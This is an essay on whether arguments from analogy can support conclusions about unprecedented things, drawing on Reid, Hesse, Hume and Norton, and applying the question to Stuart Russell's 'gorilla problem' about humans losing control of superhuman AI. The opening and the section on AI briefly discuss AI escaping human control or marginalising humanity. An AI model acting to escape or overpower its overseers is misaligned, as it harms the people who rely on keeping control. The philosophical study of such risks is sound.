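# Whether analogies from ordinary experience can support conclusions about systems without precedent

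## What an argument from analogy is, and what makes a system unprecedented

An argument from analogy infers from known similarities between two things that they are alike in a further respect. Doctors, judges and scientists all reason this way, mostly about familiar things. It is less clear how well such an argument can support a conclusion about something nobody has encountered before. A recurring example in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is whether the fate of other species under human dominance is evidence about what would happen to humans living alongside more capable machines.

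The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A Cato Institute review of the book quotes him as saying that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that because human intelligence gives people power over other species, and people will build systems of superhuman intelligence, people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. The gorillas' position is hardly in dispute, but people disagree about whether it bears on machines at all and, if it does, how much.

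### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the bare form with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two things, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Q is also true of S.
3. So Q, or something close to it (call it Q*), is probably or plausibly true of T as well.

An argument from analogy uses what is known about a familiar source, S, to conclude that a less known target, T, shares some property, Q. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so they can give it only some degree of support. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named the parts of the comparison. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses between source and target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy is everything known about the source that might or might not hold of the target. Q starts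 in the neutral analogy, and accepting the conclusion moves it to the positive analogy.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave what became a textbook example in 1785. Reid named five other planets (Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury), went through their resemblances to the earth, and concluded that they too might have inhabitants. Laid out in columns, with the likenesses at the top and the inferred feature at the foot, his argument looks like this:

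| Earth (source) | The other planets (target) |
|---|---|
| Goes round the sun | All go round the sun |
| Takes its light from the sun | All take their light from the sun |
| Turns on its axis, and so has day and night | Some are known to turn on their axes |
| Has a moon that gives light at night | Some have moons |
| Moves under the law of gravitation | All move under the same law |
| Has its own distance from the sun and its own year | Have other distances and other periods |
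| Has air, water and moderate warmth at the surface | Largely unknown in 1785 |
| Has living creatures | May have living creatures |

Reid's whole negative analogy consists of the different distances and periods, which he conceded in a passing clause. He did not mention air, water or warmth, which the table lists under the neutral analogy. A modern reader will notice that these matter more than anything he did mention.

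Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, pointed out in 1966 that such a table contains two kinds of relations. Horizontal relations run across the table and are resemblances between the two domains, such as that between the earth's moon and Jupiter's moons. Vertical relations run down a single column and connect the features of one thing with each other. On earth, for example, sunlight feeds plants and plants feed animals. Reid lists many resemblances but gives few vertical relations, since he does not say which of the shared features the earth's living things depend on. Hesse thought a sound analogy needed causal vertical relations, a requirement known as the causal condition.

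Counting likenesses is not enough without considering the vertical relations, as the encyclopedia shows with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" has among line segments. In both cases, everything bears the relation to itself, if A bears it to B then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. The likeness is real but irrelevant to the conclusion, and recognising this requires some knowledge of swans and lines. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, or even a plausible candidate.

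The gorilla comparison has the same form, but its likenesses are between relations. *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry by the cognitive psychologist Gentner (2025), defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The comparison therefore doesn't require a data centre to look like a primate. Humans are the dominant party in the source and the dependent party in the target. The positive analogy is that one party surpasses another in intelligence and owes its existence to it. The negative analogy includes the fact that gorillas' ancestors did not set out to make humans, chose nothing about them and could not test them first. The goals the machines would have belong to the neutral analogy, which is awkward because the gorillas' troubles come largely from what people want, including farmland and timber.

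Some evidence suggests that people draw analogies more readily from surface resemblance than from shared structure. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a given scenario and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure was similar. Expertise narrows the gap, but the ease with which a comparison comes to mind is still poor evidence that it is apt. This applies both to the gorilla comparison and to the more reassuring comparison of AI with the pocket calculator.

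### Illustrating, investigating and raising a probability

People ask quite different things of an analogy, and it is easy to hear a bigger claim than the speaker made.

A teacher who compares electric current to water flowing through a pipe is using the analogy as an illustration. The evidence about current comes from elsewhere, so if the comparison fails, the class loses a teaching aid but no evidence. Gorillas can also serve as an illustration, by helping readers picture what it is like to depend on the goodwill of a more intelligent party.

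People may also use an analogy to show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails only gave him a reason to run those tests. Charles Darwin also claimed little for the likeness between a breeder's selection and nature's. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that it helped to make his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that one should see whether the hypothesis explained the facts.

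Reid admired a related use of analogy by Bishop Joseph Butler, who used it to defend religion but not to prove it. Butler argued that an objection to religious doctrine had no force because it would apply just as strongly to known facts of nature. Such an argument can answer the charge that an idea is absurd, but it doesn't support the idea.

A more ambitious use of analogy is to raise the probability of a conclusion. Reid thought physicians could do this because human bodies are so alike that what cures one will probably cure another. In 1843, John Stuart Mill went further and held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion.

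The extra demand shows up once the claim is in symbols. Write P* for the target's having the shared features and Q* for its having the inferred one. Learning P* raises the probability of Q* only if

P(P* | Q*) > P(P* | not Q*),

that is, only if the shared features are more to be expected in a target that has the inferred feature than in one that lacks it. Reid's planets go round the sun, and they would go round it just as surely if they were barren. To claim that any of his likenesses favoured life, he needed some idea of how often barren worlds share it. He had one inhabited planet to go on and none that he knew to be barren.

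Deciding to investigate an idea does not require that comparison. It requires some reason to single the idea out from everything else that is possible, no conflict with what is already known, and a judgement that looking is worth the effort. That judgement depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. For example, a faint smell of gas is reason enough to check the stove, even for someone who has checked it twenty times and found nothing. An analogy can therefore justify an inquiry even when the probability that the idea is true is unknown or low.

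This may resolve an old disagreement about Reid. In 1933, L. Susan Stebbing found his argument "suggestive" because its conclusion was so weak. Mill appears to have rejected it because we know so little about the properties that might matter. Both can be right, since the question could be worth investigating with a telescope even if the listed similarities give no basis for estimating a probability.

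"Plausible" can mean either possible or likely, and this ambiguity affects the AI debate as well. Campanella (2024), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, calls the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity "as plausible as human evolution itself". The comparison supports him if he means that such a thing has happened once and is not absurd, but not if he means that it is likely, because a single past occurrence does not show how often such events happen. Russell's argument from other species has a more modest conclusion, that people face a problem, which is a reason to start work. He also says that the usual way of designing AI makes loss of control almost inevitable, but he bases that on a separate argument about how hard it is to specify human objectives completely and correctly.

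### What "unprecedented" can mean

David Hume objected that familiar analogies lose their authority when applied beyond experience. To use this objection, we have to say where experience ends, and a thing can lie outside experience in at least three ways.

Sometimes the quantity is familiar and only its value is new. Suppose a river gauge has a century of readings, and this winter the water stands a metre above the highest of them. Nobody has observed how this river behaves at that height. Once the water tops the embankment, ten more centimetres may do more damage than the whole metre before, and the earlier readings give no sign of this.

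Something can also be unprecedented because it is of a new kind. For example, a family that has only kept dogs takes in a tortoise. In November the tortoise stops eating and lies still. A dog doing this would be seriously ill, but the tortoise may be hibernating. More years of keeping dogs would not have helped the family, because the same signs can have a different cause in a tortoise.

A single case with no comparison class is stranger, since every part of it may be ordinary. Suppose two sisters inherit a disused lighthouse and want to open a school in it. To estimate the chance that the school will still be open in five years, one could use the survival rate of new schools, small family businesses, or converted historic buildings. Each of these groups is a possible reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. The three rates will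 differ, and the facts about the lighthouse don't determine which to use.

A case can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The record flood can be compared with thousands of floods on other rivers, and a vet would be familiar with the tortoise that is new to the family. The conditions also call for different kinds of help, such as a survey of the embankment, some knowledge of reptiles, or a reason for preferring one set of past cases to another. If a writer calls something unprecedented without saying in which sense, readers can't tell what an analogy would have to overcome.

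### Why AI raises the question

Advanced AI here means possible future systems that exceed people at most intellectual work and act with little supervision. Such systems could be unprecedented in all three senses. Their abilities would lie beyond the human range, they might be a new kind of agent, and their first arrival would happen only once.

The way developers make AI systems adds to the difficulty. For a modern system, they write a learning procedure that adjusts a very large neural network against examples or rewards, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. They first train a language model, for instance, to predict the next word in a text. They then find out much of what the system can do by trying it. That may be one reason people compare AI with things that evolved or grew up, as well as with things people designed.

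The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 are already hard to summarise. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*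 (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Results look different for work that a computer cannot check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The same month, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

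The most serious arguments are about superintelligence, not any of these systems. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and also discusses what people should do once they have built a superintelligence. Nobody has built one yet, so there is nothing to observe, whereas Reid could see the planets he argued about through a telescope.

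## Hume's case that familiar analogies lose authority beyond experience

The classic statement of the objection is in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where Hume gives two replies to a theological theory of causation. The first is general enough to cast doubt on almost any reasoning about unfamiliar things.

### God and the billiard balls

Occasionalism is the doctrine that God directly causes every event. On this view, when one billiard ball strikes another, the first ball has no power to move the second, and the collision is only the occasion on which God moves the second ball. Hume traces the doctrine to Nicolas Malebranche and other followers of Descartes and reconstructs how a careful person might arrive at it.

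Most people think they perceive the force by which familiar causes work, as when food nourishes a body or a stone falls. They appeal to an invisible intelligence only for events like earthquakes and plagues, where they can see no cause. Some philosophers notice that nobody perceives a force in the familiar cases either, only that one event regularly follows another. They then extend the popular explanation of earthquakes to every event. When one billiard ball strikes another, they say, God moves the second. Because nobody understands how a body acts on a mind or a mind on a body, they think God also produces the sensation when something stirs the eye or ear, and lifts the arm when a person decides to lift it. Some also hold that when a person calls up an idea, God supplies it.

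Each step repeats the reasoning of the one before, and Hume's first reply grants that the whole chain might be "ever so logical". But he argues that a conclusion so remote from common life should still raise "a strong suspicion, if not an absolute assurance", that the reasoning has gone beyond human faculties. He writes that "we are got into fairy land" long before the last steps, and that we have no reason to think "our usual analogies and probabilities" have any authority there. He compares human reason to a sounding line too short for the water. The occasionalists may feel that experience guides them at every step, but he calls this a "fancied experience" because they apply it to things entirely outside experience.

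His second reply is a separate argument against the occasionalists, who deny power to bodies because nobody understands how a body acts. Hume answers that nobody understands how a mind acts either, even a supreme one. People get their idea of God by reflecting on their own minds, and they find no perceptible power there. If ignorance were a good reason to deny power to a billiard ball, it would be an equally good reason to deny it to God. The occasionalists are therefore inconsistent whether or not their subject lies beyond experience. Someone who thought analogies held throughout the universe could accept this argument, so its success does not support the fairy-land reply.

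Remoteness from common life is not enough to discredit a conclusion, either. In his *Introduction* to the *Enquiry*, Millican (2007) observes that relativity and quantum mechanics forced scientists to accept that a theory can be true without making intuitive sense. He rightly counts this as a vindication of Hume's outlook, but it also shows that strangeness alone is a poor test. Physicists could derive predictions from those theories and check them by measurement, which nobody could do with the claim that God moves the second ball. Hume's fairy-land reply therefore needs a better reason than strangeness, and he has one in his account of how people learn from experience.

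### How experience produces an expectation

Hume starts from how little people can predict without experience. Adam on his first day, he says, could not have learned from looking at a clear, flowing stream that he might drown in it. Someone new to physics who was handed two smooth pieces of marble would not guess that they are hard to pull straight apart but easy to slide sideways. Hume thinks people imagine they would have known in advance what one billiard ball does to another because long familiarity has hidden their ignorance from them.

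Repetition lets us predict effects despite this ignorance. Someone who sees one ball strike another for the first time can report only that one motion followed the other. After several collisions, he expects the second ball to move. The later collisions contained nothing that the first one lacked, so Hume concludes that the change is in the observer, who has acquired a habit of expecting the usual effect when he sees the cause. Hume calls this habit custom.

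The habit also depends on likeness, because the new collision is a different event from the old ones. Bread nourished me yesterday, and I expect today's loaf to do the same because it looks and feels the same. Hume therefore describes all reasoning about matters of fact as "a species of Analogy". When the causes are entirely alike, as with two pieces of iron, the analogy is perfect and nobody doubts the result. When they are less alike, the inference is weaker but keeps some force. An anatomist who has clearly shown that blood circulates in a frog or a fish has "a strong presumption" that it circulates in every animal. On this view, no sharp line separates learning from experience and arguing by analogy, since even the step from one loaf to the next is an analogy, though the loaves differ so little that nobody notices making it.

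Hume's fairy-land reply follows fairly directly. An expectation gets its authority from repeated conjunctions among things like the one in question. Nobody has watched a god produce an effect, so custom gives us no basis for expectations about how gods act. The occasionalist has spent his life watching people decide to do things and then do them. He extends the habit he formed that way to a different sort of being, and his conclusion still feels to him like experience.

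However, Hume also argued that nothing justifies the habit even in the case of bread. The course of nature could change without contradiction, and anyone who cites its past regularity as evidence that it won't is assuming what they need to prove. An occasionalist could answer that he and the baker are therefore in the same position. Millican's reading helps answer this objection. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains doubts so radical that they extend even to our trust in logic, and Millican remarks that if everything is equally doubtful, most people will keep whatever beliefs they find comfortable. He finds the *Enquiry* more potent because in it Hume accepts that human reason rests on something like instinct, then uses that same reason to separate disciplined science from superstition.

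If that is right, analogies have ordinary authority when we reason about loaves and billiard balls and lose it in fairy land, though they never had any deeper guarantee. Hume would hardly warn that analogies lose their authority at a certain point if he thought they had none before it. This ordinary authority also comes in degrees. In the *Treatise*, Hume separates "proofs", such as the evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, from "probabilities", which leave some doubt, although both come only from experience.

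### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who cites the fairy-land passage could be making any of these claims, all of which Hume makes or at least proposes somewhere:

- An analogy gives less support as the likeness between source and target weakens.
- An argument gives less support as its chain of steps gets longer.
- An analogy gives no support at all outside the sphere of experience.
- Nobody can infer a cause from its effect if the two are unlike anything else known.

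The claim about likeness is the most modest, since it is hard to dispute and rules nothing out in advance. In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Hume gives it to Philo, the sceptic, who says that "every departure on either side diminishes the probability". Philo illustrates it in Part II with the circulation of the blood. Once we have found it in some people, we don't doubt that it takes place in others. If we have found it only in frogs and fishes, we have a strong presumption that it takes place in people too. The inference from blood in animals to sap in plants is much weaker, and Philo adds that those who hastily drew it were wrong.

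The claim about chains is different, since a chain can be long without ever leaving familiar ground. A detective may need ten inferences to connect a stolen bicycle with a thief. If each has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones are correct, the probability that all ten are correct is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

That is the probability that the whole chain holds, so a long argument for a surprising conclusion is weaker than it feels. But the conclusion can be more probable than the chain, because the thief may be guilty even if one of the inferences is mistaken. If there were a 20% chance of his guilt in the cases where the chain breaks, the total probability of his guilt would be 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.2), or about 0.48.

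Hume's reason for distrusting long chains was psychological. In the *Treatise* he holds that a long chain convinces less than an immediate inference "however infallible the connexion of each link may be esteem'd". As UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explain, he thinks that belief draws its force from a present impression or memory, and that the force fades as the mind moves away from it. Multiplying the probabilities shows no such loss, since ten infallible steps leave a probability of 1. Hume's description of how conviction fades is not much use for criticizing an argument, which requires calculating how much conviction ought to fade.

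Hume also saw a counterexample in our belief in ancient events, which has not faded even though it depends on an enormous chain of witnesses, copyists and printers. He explains in the *Treatise* that most of the links resemble one another, so the mind runs along them easily without considering each in turn. Again, this explains why people keep believing, but resemblance doesn't help the probability unless the links are also reliable. A thousand steps that are each 0.9999 reliable leave a probability of about 0.90, while a thousand equally uniform steps at 0.9 leave practically nothing. Uniform links do let someone check how reliable copying is in general and apply the answer to every copy. The occasionalist's few links run from bodies to sensations to thoughts, and nobody has a record of success with any of them.

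### Causes that resemble nothing else

The claim about singular causes comes from Section 11 of the *Enquiry*, where Hume reports a conversation with "a friend who loves sceptical paradoxes". The friend argues that if we know a cause only by its effect, we should assume it has just enough power to produce that effect. If one pan of a balance holds ten ounces and rises, the hidden weight in the other must exceed ten ounces, but the observer has no reason to think that it exceeds a hundred. Likewise, people who infer a god from the order of the world may credit that god with only as much wisdom and goodness as the world displays, so they may not predict a better world to come by assuming the god has more.

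Speaking as himself, Hume objects that we make such predictions all the time. Anyone who sees a half-built house among heaps of brick and mortar infers that builders are at work and will finish it. A single footprint on a beach is evidence of a second one that the tide has washed away. The friend replies that these inferences draw on much other experience of human beings. Someone who knew of humans only from that one print could infer only that something of the right shape had made it. He says God is "a single being in the universe" and belongs to no species or genus, so there are no other members from which we could infer what we haven't seen.

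At the end Hume raises a more radical doubt. He says we can infer one thing from another only when we have found the two kinds constantly conjoined, and he does not see how anyone could form any conjecture about the cause of an "entirely singular" effect. The friend had allowed the inference from the world to a designer and objected only to the further conclusions people drew from it, but this doubt threatens the inference itself.

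Readers can dispute how much of this is Hume's own view. He says that he can "by no means approve" of many of his friend's principles, but he may have meant this sincerely or said it out of prudence because he was writing about religion. He raises the closing doubt in his own voice, though he proposes it "without insisting on it". There is a decent case for taking this doubt as his, since it also follows more directly from his account of custom than anything the friend says.

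Hume's doubt applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests. If a thing resembles nothing else, habits formed from experience of other things don't apply to it. But Hume also doubts whether a cause could be so singular as to have no parallel, and it is hard to think of an example. Many things are the first of their kind, but that is far from being entirely singular. A school in a disused lighthouse may be the only one in the world, but it is still a school, a small business and an old building.

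### Whether weak support can shrink to none

Hume's remaining claim is that analogies have no authority at all outside the sphere of experience. This can seem like the extreme case of the claim about likeness, in which an analogy gives less support as the likeness weakens, and none once the likeness is gone.

The problem is that, on this reasoning, an analogy still gives some support as long as any likeness remains. Hume says nearly this in the *Treatise*, in the section on the probability of causes (1.3.12). An experiment loses force when we transfer it to cases that are not exactly similar, but it can still be the foundation of some probability if any resemblance remains, and some nearly always does. In the *Enquiry*, the friend says that God bears less analogy to any other being than the sun does to a wax candle. The comparison is meant to show extreme unlikeness, but the sun and a candle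 both give light and heat. Someone who had seen only candles could learn a little about the sun from them, but would also get a good deal wrong.

Endless weakening would not help Hume's case either. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he argued that every judgement leaves room for doubt about our own reliability, that this doubt leaves room for another, and that endless reductions, however small, must bring any probability down to nothing. This is mathematically mistaken. If we start with 1 and multiply by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on in the same pattern, the number keeps getting smaller but never falls below one half.

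A better defence of the absolute claim appeals to rival analogies. Later in the *Dialogues*, Philo suggests that the world resembles an animal or a vegetable more than a machine, so it might have come from something like an egg or a seed. If we should expect the order we see just as much from a seed as from a designer, that order gives no reason to prefer the designer. Each analogy has a little force alone, but together they favour neither origin. Rivals can therefore reduce an analogy's support from weak to none, but only when somebody has found them and shown that they fit about as well. Whether this happens depends on the particular argument, and remoteness from experience makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

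Hume can also be defended on grounds of relevance, which fits his account of custom well. Suppose a child has met only two cats, both grey and both bad-tempered. She can't tell whether the colour has anything to do with the temper. When she meets a grey rabbit, she doesn't know whether she has even a little evidence about its temper, because she doesn't know whether greyness is a relevant likeness. We normally learn which likenesses are relevant from repeated experience. Without it, we don't know how much support an analogy provides, and for someone deciding what to believe, that may be nearly as bad as having no support.

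On this defence, the fairy-land reply does identify a limit on analogy, but the limit depends on which connections people have tested rather than, as Hume describes it, on which objects they have seen. A child who had learned what makes cats bad-tempered might say something sensible about her first rabbit. Conversely, a person can be surrounded by familiar objects and have no idea which of their features go together. So a critic who uses the reply against an analogy cannot just show that its target is new, but has to show that nobody knows whether the likenesses bear on the conclusion, or that equally good analogies support a different one.

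### The prince who had never seen ice

Hume's chapter on miracles contains a case that tests the objection further. An Indian prince refused to believe the first reports he heard about the effects of frost, because he had never known water to be anything but liquid. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true.

Hume explains in a note why the prince's experience gave no warning. Water stays fully liquid until it reaches the freezing point and then turns hard, rather than thickening gradually as the air gets colder, so someone who had watched it at every temperature of a warm country would have seen no sign that it could freeze. Hume says that freezing happens "contrary to the rules of analogy". More such observations would only have made the prince more confident.

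Here the sceptic relied on the familiar analogy. The prince reasoned from water at home to water in Muscovy, the kind of extension Hume forbids in the fairy-land passage. Hume seems aware of this. He says that the people of Sumatra, who have seen water only in their own climate, "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it would do in a Russian winter, because putting water in an unknown situation is a new experiment and its result is always uncertain. So the objection applies equally to someone who is sure that nothing unusual will happen and to someone who is sure that something will.

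On the most charitable reading, the prince reasoned justly in asking for strong testimony, but would have been wrong to rule out solid water. Suppose he thought the odds were 999 to 1 against water ever turning solid, and that a traveller was 50 times more likely to tell such a story if it was true than if it was false. After one traveller's report, he should put the probability at about 5%. After a second it would be about 71%, and after a third about 99%, provided that the travellers were not repeating one another. He could therefore reasonably disbelieve the first report and believe the third. If he had started by treating solid water as impossible, no number of reports could have changed his mind.

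In his discussion of miracles, Hume imagines that authors in all languages agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers find the same tradition everywhere. He says philosophers ought then to accept the event as certain and look for its causes, partly because the decay of nature is "rendered probable by so many analogies". Nobody has seen nature as a whole decay, so Hume is using analogies with things that do decay to lend some probability to an event without precedent, and relying on testimony to make it certain. This fits a rule that analogies count for less beyond experience much better than a rule that they count for nothing.

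Both cases depend on witnesses. Someone had been to Muscovy, and in the imagined history people all over the earth had experienced the darkness. The cases are less helpful for judging something that nobody has seen.

### Cleanthes, Philo and the other earths

In the *Dialogues*, Hume considers something no one witnessed, the origin of the world. He wrote most of the book in 1751–2 and was still revising it shortly before his death in 1776. Its speakers take God's existence for granted, and in Part II Demea, the most orthodox of them, says that the question concerns God's nature. Cleanthes thinks that experience can answer it. He calls the world "nothing but one great machine", made up of countless smaller machines whose parts fit each other precisely. Machines come from minds, he argues, so the world probably comes from something like a mind.

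Philo replies with the example of a house. We are certain that a house had a builder because we have seen houses being built. The universe is not much like a house, and nobody has watched a universe begin. We would need to have observed the origin of worlds to learn from experience that they come from minds.

Cleanthes has a good answer, which is that the same complaint could be made against Copernicus, who held that the earth goes round the sun. Nobody had seen the earth do this from outside, or seen other earths move. Cleanthes suggests that if Philo's standard rules out a designer, it also rules out modern astronomy, which neither of them wants to give up.

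Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths. The moon is one, and we see it turn, and Venus is another. The planets all go round the sun, and moons go round Jupiter and Saturn. He claims that such analogies are the only proofs of the Copernican system, and he challenges Cleanthes to produce similar ones for his own theory.

In Aristotle's physics, as Millican explains, everything below the moon was made of earth, water, air and fire, while the heavenly bodies were made of a fifth element that naturally moved in circles. On that view, an inference from stones to planets would have been as bad as one from people to God, and for the same reason. Then in 1609–10 Galileo saw mountains and valleys on the moon through his telescope, and he could estimate their size from their shadows. He also found four moons orbiting Jupiter. According to Philo, astronomers first established how similar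 the moon was to the earth, then went on to the planets, and so made the heavenly bodies proper objects of experience.

Philo concedes a lot when he accepts a conclusion about something nobody had observed, the motion of the earth round the sun, on the strength of observations of other things. He also accepts that the range of experience can grow. The planets were once far outside it, and people brought them inside by finding and checking intermediate cases, without having to travel to them. So when a critic says that a subject lies beyond experience, it is fair to ask whether intermediate cases could bring it closer, and whether anyone has looked for them.

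Hume does not concede that just any resemblance is enough. The design argument goes directly from houses to the universe, and Cleanthes has no partly formed worlds to offer as intermediate cases. The astronomers' evidence, unlike the occasionalists' chain of reasoning, consisted of separate observations of the moon, Venus and the satellites of Jupiter, so a mistake about one did not undermine the others.

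Philo exaggerates when he says that analogies were the only proofs. Telescopes showed that Venus has phases, from a crescent to an almost full disc, and Millican describes these as decisive evidence against the old model of the planetary orbits. Astronomers worked out how Venus would look under each arrangement of the orbits and then checked. This required Venus to resemble the earth only in being a solid body lit by the sun.

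The same planets also show a limit to his answer. Thomas Reid relied on many of the likenesses that Philo lists when he argued that the planets might have inhabitants. Those likenesses worked well as evidence that the earth moves, because astronomers could watch the other planets moving. But nobody had seen anything alive on those planets, so familiarity with their orbits did not help support a conclusion about life.

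## The reply that shared causes and laws can carry an analogy to unseen cases

The planets' likenesses to the earth supported Philo's conclusion about the earth's motion but not Reid's about life on the planets. A defender of analogy can explain this difference without appealing to how remote the planets are. Gravitation moves the earth in the same way as it moves Venus, but Reid did not know which of his likenesses, if any, produce living things.

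On this view, an analogy supports a conclusion when the same cause or law connects the shared features to the inferred one in both source and target. Overall likeness matters little, and no one needs to have seen the target. But it is hard to know whether a law holds in a place no one can examine. People who accept the general view still disagree about how anyone could know this, most of all in cases like black holes, where almost all the evidence comes from the source.

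### Why counting likenesses fails

Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in the next one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no correct way to count properties. Splitting the one difference into ten smaller ones lowers the probability to nine in nineteen, or about 0.47. The listed properties aren't a random sample either, because whoever lists them usually has a conclusion in mind.

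Counting similarities more carefully would not help. Achinstein's swans and line segments match in every logical property he compares, but that match doesn't support an inference from one to the other. The logic of the relation "has the same colour as" doesn't explain why swans of one colour flock together, since "weighs the same as" has the same logical properties and nobody supposes that swans flock by weight.

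An extra likeness can even make a conclusion less probable. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold is bad for life, so the analogy gives more support to the conclusion that Mars had life then than to the conclusion that it has life now. Recognizing this requires knowing how cold affects living things.

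### Hesse's three requirements

One of Hesse's three requirements for analogies in science is a causal condition. The known likenesses must be causally linked to the inferred feature in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target.

Hesse also required a material analogy, in which the source and target share features that people can observe before they have a theory of either. People noticed that echoes resemble reflections long before they could explain sound or light. A formal analogy is a match between equations. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of water times a constant. Hesse did not think a formal analogy could support a prediction without some material likeness.

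Hesse's remaining requirement was that the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. The total amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, and this is central to the theory of fluids. When physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by her standard.

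Each requirement excludes some good arguments. Mathematicians reason by analogy about objects that nobody can observe, so their analogies are never material. Physicists have also succeeded with purely formal analogies. According to the philosopher Mark Steiner, Schrödinger guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation by manipulating mathematical analogies with no known physical basis, and Steiner thought this success should puzzle us.

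Benjamin Franklin's inference about lightning is hard to reconcile with Hesse's causal condition. In 1749 he listed twelve respects in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path, its noise and its power to melt metals and kill animals. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so he inferred that it would probably attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. However, such a long and varied list is some evidence that lightning and the electrical fluid are the same thing, in which case pointed metal would attract both. Franklin therefore had reason to suspect a common cause even though he could not describe it, and a looser version of Hesse's condition could allow for this.

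Whether a difference between two cases is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This is a good reason to suspect that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given total edge length, even though the difference between two dimensions and three seems essential.

### Galileo's mountains and Norton's "fact of analogy"

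The philosopher of science John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for general requirements. On his account, every good analogical inference rests on some local fact that covers both source and target, which he calls the fact of analogy. A scientist first finds evidence for that fact, then combines the fact with observations of the target to reach the conclusion. Bartha (2020) sets out and criticises this account in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*.

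His simplest example is Galileo's 1610 argument that the moon has mountains. Galileo watched through his telescope as the edge of the sunlight advanced across the moon's face. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of it, and the advancing light eventually joined them. Similarly, at dawn on earth, the sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow.

The same reasoning gives the height of the mountains. Suppose a lit peak lies a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge of the light. With a radius of 1,000 miles, that is a distance of 100 miles. The ray that lights the peak grazes the surface at the edge of the light, where it makes a right angle with the moon's radius. The radius and the ray are therefore the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the line from the moon's centre to the peak is the long side. The peak's height is the amount by which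 that line exceeds the radius:

√(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000 ≈ 5 miles.

If the peak were 200 miles beyond the edge, the same calculation would give about 20 miles, so the answer depends heavily on measuring the distance accurately.

The inference requires only that sunlight travels in straight lines, that the moon is roughly an opaque sphere, and that the bright points are places where sunlight strikes the surface. It doesn't depend on whether the moon has air or what it is made of. A special element in heavenly bodies, which a follower of Aristotle could insist on, would matter only if it bent light or glowed by itself. Norton admits that accepting the fact of analogy carries some risk, since something other than sunlight might have produced the points. Galileo's observations reduce that risk, because there is no reason for fires on the moon to appear just ahead of the sunrise.

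This may no longer be an argument from analogy. Norton himself says that Galileo's inference works mainly by placing the moon in a larger class of illuminated bodies, of which the earth is a convenient example. An orange lit by a lamp would have served as well. If we already know the law, we can apply it directly to the target without using the source.

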